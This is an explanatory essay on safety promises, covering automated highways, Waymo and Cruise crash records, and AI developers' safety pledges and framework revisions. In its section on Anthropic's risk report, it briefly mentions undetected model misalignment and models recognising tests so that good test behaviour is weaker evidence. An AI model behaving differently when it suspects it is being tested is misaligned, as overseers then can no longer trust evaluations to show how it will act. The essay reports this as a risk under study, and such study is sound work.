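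| Cars with the equipment | In the automated lane | Left for the other three lanes (room for 6,600) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 8,360 | 1,760 cars too many |
| 10% | 880 | 7,920 | 1,320 cars too many |
| 25% | 2,200 | 6,600 | Same as before |
| 40% | 3,520 | 5,280 | Room for 2,100 more cars |

Even a successful automated lane would raise the capacity of the whole road only from 8,800 to 10,900 cars an hour, a gain of 24 percent, because the promised doubling or tripling of flow applied to that lane alone. An official who converted a lane early would have had to explain to 95 percent of drivers why their traffic jam was longer and why people who could afford a new kind of car had a lane to themselves.

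Building an extra lane avoids the jam but is expensive. In a 1997 Government Technology article, Richard Bishop, the federal program manager, said equipping a mile of highway would cost less than $10,000, while building a new mile cost between $1 million and $100 million. That comparison was fair only if an existing lane was available. The consortium expected dedicated lanes in cities to cost about as much as carpool lanes, with separate ramps, though it argued that a state would need to build half as many. Widening a road cost an average of more than $1 million per mile in the early 1990s, and far more in large cities.

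If Bishop's figure is right, the road equipment cost less than a tenth of RCA's estimate, even before adjusting for 37 years of inflation, and states still did not want the lanes. RCA's system was "too expensive for practical use", according to the Henry Ford museum's page *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*. Cheaper electronics had since removed much of that obstacle, but providing the lane and enough cars to fill it remained a problem.

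Mixed traffic was the obvious way around the problem, and RCA had chosen it in the 1950s for this reason. A buyer could use the car on any suitable road from the first day, and the state would not have to give up a lane. But the consortium had found that mixed traffic offered little gain in safety or capacity. Dedicated lanes alone did not guarantee a gain either. The consortium's models gave between 1,500 and 5,000 cars an hour for automated cars that used dedicated lanes without forming platoons, and the low end is worse than human driving. The large, reliable gains came from platoons in their own lanes, which were the hardest arrangement to start.

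### Who would pay for the crashes

Most lawsuits over car crashes in the 1990s were between drivers or their insurers, because drivers caused most crashes. On an automated highway the driver would not be in control, so an injured person would sue the carmaker, the electronics supplier or the agency that ran the road.

Automation could leave a carmaker worse off even if it made roads as safe as promised, because the carmaker could be liable for more crashes. Suppose that 100 crashes happen on a road each year and that carmakers are liable for 5 of them, about the share that the Indiana specialists traced with certainty to vehicle defects. If automation prevents 80 of the crashes and carmakers are liable for all of the remaining 20, they face four times as many claims as before, even though the road has one-fifth as many crashes.

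A higher price for the car could cover the liability claims, since drivers would need less insurance of their own. Courts, insurers and possibly legislatures would first have to settle the rules, before anybody sells the cars. The consortium held a two-day workshop on liability in February 1997 with carmakers, state officials, lawyers who usually sued companies and lawyers who defended them. Carmakers, suppliers and insurers still doubted that anyone had studied liability well enough to justify a fast schedule.

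### More traffic, more fuel

Planners and environmentalists worried about what would happen once the lanes filled up. Faster commutes might encourage people to live farther out, and the extra cars would have to exit onto streets without automation. Governments had already justified the Interstates largely as a cure for congestion. But according to Peter Norton's history, reviewed in Resilience, General Motors was saying in the 1990s that congestion was worse than ever after four decades and $100 billion.

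A study for the consortium estimated that platoons would use up to 25 percent less fuel per mile, because cars that follow closely face less air resistance. The consortium did not report the effect on total fuel use. That omission matters, because a rise in travel of one third would cancel the saving:

$$0.75 \times 1.33 \approx 1.$$

The platoons were supposed to at least double the flow in their lane. Some of the added cars would have come from other roads, reducing fuel use there, so total fuel use could have risen or fallen. Officials deciding whether to support the lanes had no estimate of the net effect.

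### Which explanation fits best?

Three explanations are plausible: the technology was not ready, the institutions could not agree, or the benefits did not justify the cost.

Immature technology does not explain why these programs stopped when they did, though there is some evidence that the technology was immature. The reporter's 1960 ride nearly ended in a collision with a parked car, Ohio State had to leave the public road, and in 1998 the Transportation Research Board's committee still considered the feasibility of fully automated systems uncertain. But no sponsor is on record as stopping because the cars did not work, and Brown, Fenton and the San Diego teams all had cars that worked under controlled conditions. The programs ended before they could fail at the hardest technical requirements, such as spotting debris and surviving a failed brake, though immature technology may well have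 stopped a later attempt.

Institutional disagreement better explains why the program stopped in the 1990s. State officials disliked dedicated lanes, carmakers worried about lawsuits, and the consortium needed nearly everyone's consent. But the members disagreed partly because no design offered each of them a clear gain. The Department had recruited prominent organizations from every industry involved and paid most of their costs, so even a slow committee would probably have agreed on such a design.

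The third explanation fits all the periods best if we revise it to focus on how costs were distributed over time and among people. Nobody showed that an automated highway network would cost the country more than it was worth, and Calspan's studies in the 1970s had found the opposite. But the first buyers, the first states to give up a lane and the first companies to accept liability would all have paid early, and most of the benefit would have gone to others years later. Only a government willing to pay for the long transition could have solved this problem, and the federal government was funding just research and a demonstration. The committee made a related criticism when it wrote that the needs justifying the accelerated approach "were not made evident".

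For 1980 this is an inference from the other cases, since the Department's reason is unknown.

### Was the consortium cut off too early?

The committee doubted that the consortium could have chosen a national design on schedule, even with full funding. It called the consortium's mission "overly optimistic", a mission that had "proved unachievable", and gave three main reasons. Seven years was too short to settle the technical, social and institutional questions. The consortium had to promote the idea as well as evaluate it. Deciding by consensus also made it slow to respond to new budgets and its own findings.

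A defender of the program can reasonably argue from the same record that the consortium lost its funding for being behind on work its sponsors had made harder. It got a little over three years of the planned seven before the notice came, and federal money fell short of the plan in two of them. The committee agreed that the unreliable funding was disruptive and financially troublesome. Congress and the Department also made the consortium devote much of its attention to a demonstration that the committee considered largely beside the main purpose. When the money ran out, the consortium's modelers were still working out how trucks and intermediate ramps would affect traffic flow, questions worth answering before giving up on the idea.

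The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The committee judged a particular mission, selecting one national system by a fixed date. Its members disagreed about whether automated highways might eventually improve safety and capacity, and they urged the Department to keep studying how vehicles could cooperate with each other and with the road. More time would probably have produced better research, but it would not have given any state a reason to be the first to convert a lane, so it probably would not have produced an agreed design.

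The Department had started to shape the replacement program before it commissioned the review, so the committee's endorsement is also weaker evidence than a verdict reached beforehand. The committee's best support for its judgment is the consortium's own reports of skeptical state officials and poor results for mixed traffic.

### What the cancellations mean for the safety promise

Because no automated highway opened, nobody found out whether one would have been safer than ordinary driving. The closest thing to a test was the consortium's computer modeling of hard braking. In one analysis, an automated car that communicated with others was several times less likely than a human-driven car to hit the vehicle ahead. The Transportation Research Board's committee wrote that there had been little research on the safety and reliability of full automation.

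It is tempting to count the cancellations as evidence against the promise. Let $S$ be the claim that automated highways would have been much safer, and $C$ the fact that the sponsors canceled. How far $C$ should change anyone's confidence in $S$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(C \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

Sponsors were probably about as likely to cancel a safe system as a dangerous one, so the cancellations are weak evidence about safety. Sponsors had no measurement of safety to react to, and the obstacles of lanes, liability and consensus would have been the same in both cases. They might have been slightly less likely to cancel a safe system, because convincing early evidence of a large benefit could have won more support. The record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the promise of safety, but it does count against the predicted dates, which depended on deployment.

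A fairly small amount of public use would have changed this. Ten miles of automated lane, the length Brown requested for RCA's test road in the early 1960s, would have logged 215,000 vehicle-miles a day if it had carried 4,300 cars an hour for five hours a day. At that rate, it would have taken a little over two years to reach 176 million miles, the death-free distance needed to match the safety of the average American road, and a little over six years to reach the roughly 500 million needed to match urban freeways. But that traffic would have required 21,500 trips a day in cars that nobody had a reason to buy.

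## Have driverless cars since delivered the promised safety?

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has come close on city streets. By June 2026 its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is nearly the figure that Lay and colleagues gave Congress for automated lanes in 1996. The robotaxis drove in ordinary traffic and needed no equipment buried in the road. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, the roads that automated highways were meant for, and other companies have released too little data to judge how safe their cars are.

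### How the guidance moved into the car

The magnets at San Diego let a car sense its position in the lane and how the road would bend. A robotaxi gets the same information by matching what its sensors detect against a map. Before opening an area, the company makes the map by driving the area and recording the lanes, curbs and traffic signals. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. Tesla disagrees and relies on cameras.

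The harder job was recognizing pedestrians, debris and the intentions of other drivers, which earlier engineers had avoided by simplifying the road. DARPA, the US military's research agency, restarted the work with three contests. In 2004 no vehicle got more than eight miles into a 142-mile desert course. Five finished a desert course in 2005, and six finished a course laid out like a town, with moving traffic, in 2007. Google hired several of the leading engineers. Over the next decade developers replaced much of their hand-written code with neural networks, programs that learn from recorded examples what a cyclist looks like or how a merging driver tends to behave.

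A car that can do this needs no dedicated lane, which removes the problem that had stopped the states. A robotaxi is useful on its first day even if it is the only one in the city, whereas the first automated lanes would have made traffic worse. One company also owns the car and its software and collects the fare, so it doesn't have to wait for a highway agency or for millions of car buyers.

Robotaxis gave up the extra capacity that automated highways promised. They don't run in platoons, and nobody expects them to double the flow of a lane. But on city streets, at least, Waymo's record contradicts the consortium's view that automated cars in mixed traffic would do little for safety.

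### The dates that companies gave

In the 2010s companies promised driverless cars within two to five years, much sooner than the 20 years usually promised for automated highways.

| Who promised, and when | What they promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people | About 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
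| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a high-volume ride service | 2021 | Ford shut down Argo AI, the developer it backed, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars providing most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in 2022, and General Motors stopped paying for them in 2024 |
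| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | Early 2020s | About 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | A small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Every predicted date was too early, as with the automated highway, but this time part of what was promised arrived. Google's forecast was only about three years too early. Waymo missed its volume target by a wide margin and still produced the best safety record in the field, so whether a company meets its dates can be poor evidence of whether it will keep its other promises.

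### What Waymo compared

Researchers at Waymo led by Kristofer Kusano have published their comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), that study found rates 80 percent lower for injury crashes and 55 percent lower for crashes that the police would record. A second study, covering 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo now updates the comparison on its website using the same methods.

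The human figure in these studies is a construction, and each step in building it affects the answer. The researchers start from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally they allow for the injury crashes that the police never hear about. In simplified form the baseline is

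$$B = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{m_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of vehicles in reported injury crashes in area $i$, $m_i$ is the miles that people drove there, $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, and $u$ is the unreported share, which federal researchers put at 32 percent.

A human crash rate compared with Waymo's has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crash per 100 miles for each driver. Waymo's rate is calculated the second way, because it counts every crash that one of its cars is in. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing total crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

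| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar everywhere, while the human baseline in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The percentage reductions therefore depend heavily on the baseline, though no plausible change to it would remove Waymo's advantage. If San Francisco's drivers crashed only as often as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction there would be 73 percent. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

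The reduction has also been stable. It was 80 percent at 7.1 million miles and 82 percent at 38 times that distance, through several software changes and expansion into new cities. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that constant changes to the cars make it hard to draw conclusions. He is right in principle, since miles driven on old software are weak evidence about new software. But about four fifths of Waymo's miles date from after 2024, so the total mostly describes fairly recent versions.

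### Empty cars and other objections

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while a robotaxi on its way to a pickup may be empty. Jang, working alone and using a language model to classify the crash reports, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 66 percent of crashes with human drivers and 28 percent of crashes with driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap.

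This weakens comparisons of injuries, but it cannot explain most of Waymo's result. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent less common. Waymo counts injuries to people outside its cars too, and crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent.

Most of the remaining crashes seem to come from other people's driving, and a dedicated lane would have kept those drivers out. Of roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, which Waymo reduced by only 48 percent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

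### What insurers found

The best outside check on Waymo comes from Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers. They took the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the federal government for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, which left 736. After reading the description of each crash, they judged that an ordinary person would have reported about 22 percent of them to the police, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver.

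Waymo's robotaxis had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance variation in the robotaxi count, the true reduction would be between about 60 and 76 percent.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison shows its biggest gain in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes in different years, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the low figure might reflect inconsistency over which crashes reach the police. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes,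 the recorded crash rate for human drivers there is too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller.

The institute also had to decide which reports to count. Some of the difficulties worked against Waymo, because companies report nearly everything rather than risk breaking the rule, and a light bump can destroy an expensive sensor.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims, which don't depend on whether crashes are reported to the police. Over 3.8 million miles, it found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

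In 2020, the institute estimated that driverless cars would avoid a third of crashes, and an industry-backed group replied that they would avoid 72 percent. The institute's 2026 measurement of 68 percent is much nearer the industry group's number, though it covers more minor crashes than the 2020 data did. But IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* gave the lower figure only for cars not programmed to put safety first. Waymo programs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so its record does not refute that estimate.

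### Safer than which driver?

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A lower rate for Waymo means that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not that its cars drive as well as a good driver. Waymo therefore also tests its software in simulation against a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for that driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

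Philip Koopman, the critic of the 94 percent figure, wants driverless cars compared with a "careful and competent" driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* illustrates the difference with a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school. The company said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 and that an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have been going 17 past double-parked cars at drop-off time, which a comparison of reaction times cannot answer. A driverless car can also be safer on average and still handle some situations worse than people do.

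Both baselines are legitimate, since a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs a comparison with the average driver and a court judging one crash needs a comparison with a careful driver. Reimer sets a third baseline, telling Sataua that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. That is a forecast of what the public will accept, and it may well be right.

### Too few miles to count deaths

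The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the American death rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles for 2024. Over Waymo's distance, that rate gives

$$271.3 \text{ million} \times \frac{1.2}{100 \text{ million}} \approx 3.3 \text{ deaths}.$$

By the 3/n rule, even a perfect record over that distance would only just show that Waymo was safer than average, and its cars have been in fatal crashes that others caused. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

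Showing that the death rate is 80 percent lower would take about 1.25 billion death-free miles. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles in March 2026. At its pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need roughly five more years to reach 1.25 billion. But even a fleet that was 80 percent safer would be expected to have three deaths over that distance, so the proof would take longer.

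Serious injuries are the best substitute for now. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, but they were in about three. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the reduction is around 85 percent. One weakness is that Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes, and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

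### The freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. A year later, on November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Similar incidents in May had led to a first nationwide pause, which Waymo began to lift in late July.

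Waymo said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. The suspension affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

The ban is consistent with the 82 percent figure, which excludes freeway miles. Waymo says it has driven too few of them to compare. Three cars among road workers would also not show up in any crash rate if they hit nobody, but a regulator has good reason to act before someone is hit. A temporary row of magnets could have led cars around the roadworks, but a car that carries its own guidance system has to detect the closure itself.

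Three cars making the same mistake in one place also points to a statistical problem, because the usual formulas for statistical confidence assume that crashes are independent. Human drivers err more or less independently, but every Waymo runs the same software. In December 2023 two of them hit the same pickup truck within minutes, because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed backward. Waymo recalled the software in all 444 cars. Later recalls followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains, and, in late 2025, reports of cars passing stopped school buses. A single update can correct the whole fleet, which no campaign to retrain human drivers could do, but it can also introduce an error in every car at once.

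Waymo's cities also get little snow, and its cars stay in areas it has mapped.

### Cruise

All of these comparisons rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves. In Jang's data, the language model labeled the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Its instructions were to use the points of contact, but its labels matched the wording of the companies' descriptions instead.

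In April 2023 Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, announced that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which compared operators in San Francisco, found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though Cruise's sample was only about 750,000 miles.

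On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then pulled toward the curb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A person caused the first collision, but few drivers would have moved the car then, so the dragging was the kind of new harm that the human-error argument leaves out.

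In meetings the next day, Cruise employees tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it, and the employees did not mention the dragging. The company's written report to the federal safety agency also left out the dragging. California suspended the driverless permits on October 24, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and recalled 950 cars.

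A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing cost and competition.

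Nobody outside Cruise could check its safety claim, and checking such claims has hardly become easier since. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes serious enough for a police report but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. The favorable evidence about driverless cars therefore comes from the one company willing to publish its mileage, which is probably not typical.

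### What the slower route achieved

The Department of Transportation's other approach in the 1990s was to add safety devices to ordinary cars one at a time. Of these devices, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, has the best field evidence. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers pool data with the federal government, studied 98 million vehicles and reported in 2025 that cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than those without it. The reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were only 9 percent less frequent in cars with the system.

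Automatic braking halves such rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of the total, so it prevents about 12 percent of an equipped car's crashes. Waymo's reduction is several times as large, but its fleet is tiny. If a quarter of American cars had automatic braking, it would prevent around 3 percent of the country's 5.9 million police-reported crashes, or about 185,000 a year. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes in the company's whole history.

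The effect on deaths is smaller than the crash numbers imply. According to an estimate in a Washington Traffic Safety Commission document, the main driver-assistance features could have prevented or softened 2.7 million crashes and 9,496 deaths in 2016 if every car had had them and they had worked. Nearly half of those deaths, 4,654, came from 519,000 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. Blind-spot warnings were relevant to 318,000 crashes but only 274 deaths.

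Partial automation, which steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises, has no comparable safety record. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that it prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with the feature crashed less, but the difference also appeared on slow roads where drivers seldom use the feature, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains it. The same year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers misusing Tesla's Autopilot. IIHS is concerned that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Honeywell's simulator work for the automated highway program had raised similar concerns in the 1990s.

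## What do AI developers promise about safety, and how have their earlier promises fared?

The promoters of automated highways and driverless cars mostly promised that the technology would make travel safer. AI developers make similar promises, but most of what they publish about safety concerns their own behavior or the dangers of their own models. These kinds of promises fail in different ways, so they need to be considered separately.

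### Three kinds of promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made all three kinds of promise. One is the benefit promise, a claim that a technology will reduce some existing harm. On its safety policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI could "revolutionize healthcare". Lay and colleagues made Congress a benefit promise in 1996 that included a number. The healthcare promise has no number, date or baseline, so nobody could ever show that it was false.

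A conduct promise is a developer's commitment to act in a certain way. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can check this promise against the publication dates. The company published one report that month and another in August.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of property claims, meaning claims that a particular system now has some safety property. Anthropic rated the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low". It considered it "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment throughout its behavior without anyone noticing. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought its defenses were only "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models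 may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

Checking a claim about a model's properties requires access to the model, which the developer controls, and checking a promised benefit can take years of use. Promises about a developer's own conduct can fail publicly within months. Developers have made detailed promises of this kind since 2023, so most of the record concerns conduct.

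### OpenAI's fifth

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team that would work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and would count them as solved when its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI therefore pledged to dedicate to the effort, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". It warned that it might not succeed.

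The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded what remained of the team, about 25 people. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got anything close to the promised amount of computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarizing a later investigation by The New Yorker, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

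One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The promise can be read in several ways, which imply very different amounts of compute when a company's total is growing. The table assumes that OpenAI had 100 units of compute available in the first year and that this doubled each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Possible meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute used |
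|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the final year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Someone who remembered only that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the problem would have been thinking of the amount in the top row, which is 15 times the amount in either of the bottom two rows. If The New Yorker's figure refers to the 2023 compute, only the bottom row is consistent with so little compute in the first year. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

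OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. After five senators asked about its safety practices in 2024, the company replied that it would still devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

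The 2023 announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the compute to one research problem, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If ordinary product safety now counts toward the pledged fifth, OpenAI could meet the pledge without doing any more of the research it announced.

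Some of that research may continue. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee, that other teams were doing some of the disbanded team's work. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for prioritizing closer testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had promised to fund.

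OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people understood it. Outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping some narrower version, because the four years run until July 2027 and nobody agreed how to measure compliance. Congress made a similar mistake in 1991 when it demanded a fully automated highway without defining one.

### Safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to the measured capabilities of its AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and to METR itself, an organization that tests AI models. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who devised the idea, explains that they wanted to force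 companies to build safeguards quickly. A company has a strong reason to build a safeguard once it has written that it cannot safely train a model without it.

Three leading developers have revised their frameworks since.

| | First version | Current version | Kept | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Capability thresholds, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, public goals with dates | The rule against training or releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards |
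| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Attention to misaligned models used inside the company | Persuasion as a tracked risk, and safeguards that stay fixed whatever rivals do |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, which trigger safeguards | Manipulation and misalignment, a stricter security level, a governance section | Its commitment to pause, according to the AI Safety Index reviewers |

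Anthropic changed its promises the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop them.

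Anthropic narrowed the security half of that standard the same month. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the company had to guard against, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called the revision minor. The company has also reported small breaches of its own rules. A 2024 review found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then changed the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

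The February 2026 rewrite mattered much more. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest safeguards into its recommendations for the industry. Its safety goals became public targets instead of "hard commitments". It gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that did not prove the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after stronger models were already out.
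- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned toward competition and growth.
- No company could provide the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons are credible, but they do not fully justify the change. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that a single company might find the later safeguards impossible, and hoped governments would help by then. Under the original rule, if that help did not come, the company would not train or release the model. The rewrite removed this consequence before it could apply. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI governance, gives the best defense of the change, arguing that it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. GovAI's researchers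 also liked the new reports, though these rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

One threshold in the new version concerns AI research that AI itself speeds up, and in April Anthropic clarified that this meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that on November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". That statement appeared in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and risks. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, since one concerns a model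 and the other a trend, but an outsider could hardly have checked either.

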